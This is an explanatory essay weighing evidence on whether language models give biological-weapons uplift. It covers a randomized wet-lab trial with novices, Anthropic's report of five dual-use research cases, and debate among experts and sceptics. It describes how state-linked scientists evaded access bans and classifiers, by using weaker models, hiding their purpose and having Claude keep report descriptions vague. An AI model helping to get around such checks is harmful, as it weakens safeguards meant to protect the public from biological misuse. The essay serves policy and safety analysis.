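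Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects, which made many of them similar to the science graduates described in Anthropic's threshold. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

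Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that they did not form a single working procedure. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

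This is almost certainly the larger study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring. Anthropic named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio as its partners, and Hong and colleagues list both among their funders and thank Anthropic staff for help with the design and operations. They state that funders had no authority over the design. (One small oddity is that Anthropic wrote about the study as if it were still to come, two weeks after the last session.)

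### Four completions against five

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed them. The p-value was 0.759 in a one-sided test for a benefit from the model.

The trial therefore found no evidence that models help novices complete the whole sequence, but it is only weak evidence that they don't. So few participants completed it that two more completions in the model group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

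The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models, and had a fair chance of missing even a large one, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people against 31. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean nine or ten completions in the model group instead of five, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

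Cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, was easier, so its result is more informative. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet-only group (P = 0.059, just short of significance). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet-only group succeeded, a significant difference. That comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, so it suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one. More than half of the internet-only group learned, without a mentor or a model, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

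After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. For the core tasks, the estimate was slightly lower, at 1.32.

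The combined estimate is more useful than the comparison of four against five because it also uses the tasks that many people completed. But it depends on the assumption that results on one task are informative about the others, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. The best guess is a modest benefit, though there may be none, and an average effect above about 2.6× is unlikely for these models and participants. Opus 4's 2.53× uplift in Anthropic's planning trial is just below that limit, but a ratio of plan scores isn't really comparable with a ratio of success rates.

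The model group also tended to make more partial progress. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group at 21 of them. These are not 21 independent results, because someone who gets an early lead on a task is likely to keep it at later steps. For each task, the researchers estimated the probability that models helped people get further, and these estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

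Most experts had expected a larger effect. In a survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the result. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which may explain some of the narrowing.

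### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rates could be read as evidence that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, and some of what participants reported fits that reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, presumably because some techniques are easier to show than to describe. The group with access to models also lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped.

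*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found another cause in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. It looked at the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right materials at a computer. In the original records, 56 people in the model group appeared to have chosen correctly, but many had requested several options at once and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve finished the task, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the 56, so the original count overstated how much trouble people had at the bench.

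Wrong advice from the models was therefore a large part of the problem, but 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed. If all 60 people in the group who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and the others would then have succeeded less often even with good advice.

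A newer model can correct an older model's bad advice much more easily than it can correct a novice's clumsy pipetting. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than the newer ones do. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't measure what a new group of novices would achieve.

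### Results that age quickly

The trial's participants mostly worked with models that were available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot refute Anthropic's much stronger claim of August 2026, which concerns Fable 5, a model released a year later.

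The design could also have biased the result in either direction, even for the models tested. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have produced better advice. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to use the models properly. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, so the trial did not test the equipment objection. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

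METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial, has proposed running a similar one about every six months, with quicker knowledge tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost. In November 2026, more than a year after the last session, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work.

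## Recorded misuse and expert judgement

Evidence about what people try to do with Claude on their own, rather than at researchers' request in a trial, comes mostly from Anthropic, because it can examine conversations that outsiders never see. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

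### The five cases

The people involved were working scientists, and at least four of the five projects had links to a state. All of them got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, and some also obscured the purpose of their work.

Two of the projects involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. One was a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the requests for help with the application, though Claude later edited some of the project's written results. The other was a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and got help with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis, choice of experiments and writing. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this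 kind of work, so all of it was done on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models.

Anthropic rated Claude's help only for the bird-flu project. It called the help "primarily clerical" and thought a stronger model would have contributed substantially more. The help it described this way included study design and coming up with ideas, which many scientists would not consider clerical.

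Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The application was for work on the virus family that includes smallpox, and Claude wrote its central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers did not block this because the project explicitly focused on weakening a virus.

The last two projects were computational. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and used Claude to write its quarterly progress reports, telling it to keep some descriptions vague. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic closed these accounts for breaking its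 regional rules. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that only vetted users should get its strongest biological capabilities.

None of the five cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, and Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It presented the cases as evidence that states of concern have significant dual-use projects whose researchers routinely get around Anthropic's access rules, not as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

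Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such projects are. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic didn't give a number for the rest.

There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the laboratory that got a complete grant application in an hour could then do anything it could not have done without Claude. Because these users were trained scientists, their cases reveal very little about the people with basic technical training who were the reason for the ASL-3 decision in 2025. The lack of amateurs among the five isn't reassuring, because Anthropic regards openly malicious requests as a sign of an unsophisticated user and deliberately reported cases without them.

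Anthropic wrote in the report that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a *sophisticated* user with dangerous research. This is consistent with its decision to protect Opus 4, because that decision concerned less skilled people.

### Reactions to the cases

Two former US officials who read the report before publication were alarmed by it, according to Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, who was responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world evidence that bad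 actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both assumed harmful intent, but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. He said that gain-of-function work at a military institution was nonetheless concerning.

The physician Céline Gounder was "very, very worried". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that no US law had required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the blocked requests, or to tell anyone about them. This objection holds whatever the scientists intended. However, Gounder's summary makes one case sound worse than it was. It describes the grant application drafted by Opus 5 as a plan to help viruses evade immune defences, while Anthropic described a study focused on weakening them. (Anthropic did add that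 the same knowledge could serve either purpose.)

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more sceptical. He told Gounder that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. The scientists' secrecy could indicate a weapons programme, or they could have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity likewise thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

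Anthropic anticipated part of this objection by noting that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science. That is a fair point, but if scientists can work on a weapon without knowing it, their conversations with Claude can't show whether they are doing so. Koblentz would look at their publications, funding and institutions, and at any other evidence that their country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect people who may be innocent. Koblentz therefore seems right that nobody can tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme.

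### Experts who share the concern

The broader argument for concern is older than these cases and doesn't depend on them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) starts from the premise that few people can cause large-scale harm with biology, and argues that language models could make existing capabilities available to many more. In a 2026 essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Amodei says that people who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the necessary skill, and fears that renting a powerful AI could give that skill to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

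Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), five researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and RAND, made a more cautious case in the *Nature* article *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. They called the technology unpredictable and its risks potentially significant. They described an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, and argued that there were far too few such efforts. They wanted governments to decide more quickly which risks deserve the most attention and what counts as adequate testing. Their argument supports Anthropic's view that the danger deserves serious study, but the paper does not show that any model gives uplift.

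OpenAI gave a warning similar to Anthropic's in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its safety framework. A model at this level could put biological or chemical weapons within reach of beginners with some relevant training by giving them "meaningful assistance". This is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, he explained that the worry was about copying threats that experts already know well, not about inventing new ones.

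OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and can't definitively predict misuse, and that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier. Its forecast was much like Anthropic's conclusion and drew on separate models and tests, but both companies had to infer real danger from stand-in tasks. By December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

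*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The figure is less useful because it combines people who think the risk has already risen with people who only expect it to. Security specialists also may know no more than anyone else about how much a model helps with laboratory work.

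Even a small increase in the risk of a pandemic could cause many deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons and that anyone can download, so the developer can't enforce safeguards. It estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million. It puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Exactly 0.1 would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase about three times as large, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. The essay acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

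### Sceptics and the burden of proof

Some of the earliest detailed criticism came from defenders of open models. In *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for restricting powerful open models. 1a3orn concluded that the best evidence came from Anthropic's statements, which relied on data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest amounted to a single experiment without a control group.

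Several commenters accepted this criticism of the evidence but thought it missed the point, because the policy paper was about future models. One, who worked at SecureBio, added that biosecurity researchers often know things they consider too dangerous to publish, though they could be wrong about them. 1a3orn replied in *Propaganda or Science* that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", and should invite trusted opponents to test its reasoning. Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming post did not meet this sensible standard. But the criticism concerns the quality of the evidence at the time and doesn't show that later models are harmless, nor did 1a3orn claim that it did.

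*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* applied a similar standard to the research as a whole, quoting Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release, not only access to information. It pointed out that one consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four experiments it reviewed, including those by RAND and OpenAI. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial, so these studies are less independent than they look.

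The paper described harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but called it "irresponsible" to dismiss that risk altogether. It disagrees with the companies largely about who has the burden of proof. The paper called for rigorous evidence before policymakers concentrated on general-purpose models, while OpenAI considers it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection is enough. Both positions are reasonable. More data would only partly settle the disagreement, which also depends on how much inconvenience to legitimate research a small chance of catastrophe can justify.

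Other sceptics doubt that a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the barrier. The United States awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that fewer people have the motive than the skill. But this only partly answers Amodei, because few people with a violent grievance would spend years on a doctorate first, while a chatbot is available straight away.

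Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, while the national security experts in the survey mostly feared that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. Experts who agree that AI raises the risk therefore disagree about whether the unskilled attacker, Anthropic's original worry, is the main concern. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, argued that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, have nothing to do with AI.

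The harshest criticism came from an anonymous biologist in June 2026. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* called the company's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering", and warned that governments are hard to control once alarmed. Anthropic loosened its biology filters two months later, which gives the complaint about execution some basis, but the charge of fear-mongering is about the company's motives.

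### What companies gain from warnings

AI companies can benefit from alarming claims. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and restrictions on open models would hurt competitors of companies like Anthropic. In the same Axios article as Heidecke's warning, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, concluded that the United States should lead the worldwide build-out of AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its five cases, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. The cases also support policies Anthropic already favoured, such as regional bans and vetted access.

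Ho and Berg see an opposite incentive, which is that a company may prefer to test or report less because finding a dangerous capability obliges it to add safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. They observed that OpenAI's section on biological risk for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for some of its earlier models. This is what one would expect if companies were under-reporting, although there could be other reasons for it.

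The two incentives affect different statements. A general warning about the whole industry costs a company little. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about AI-derived biological weapons in June 2026, but their agreement is weak evidence because the letter committed none of them to anything expensive. When a company finds that its own model needs restrictions that drive away paying scientists, exaggerating the danger would lose it money. The ASL-3 decision and the limits on Fable 5 therefore deserve more weight than general warnings. Reassuring statements, such as a verdict that a new model is below a threshold, deserve the most distrust because they let a company release its product with fewer restrictions.

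The threat report doesn't fit well with the suspicion that Anthropic is trying to frighten people or the suspicion that it is hiding problems. In it, Anthropic says that the cases don't show an imminent threat and admits that its classifiers had little effect on the toxin research.

Honest testing could still miss the danger. Mowshowitz complained in November 2026 that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, though it usually decides well. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants in two planning exercises guessed that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capability. He expects someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that now hold these models back, which could happen without any new release.

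Ho and Berg suggest putting more trust in outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and SecureBio, but note that they may not get access to the newest models before release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center and co-wrote the *Nature* comment, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the five cases. His main worry was that US policy still did not require anyone to evaluate frontier models for biological risks to national security.
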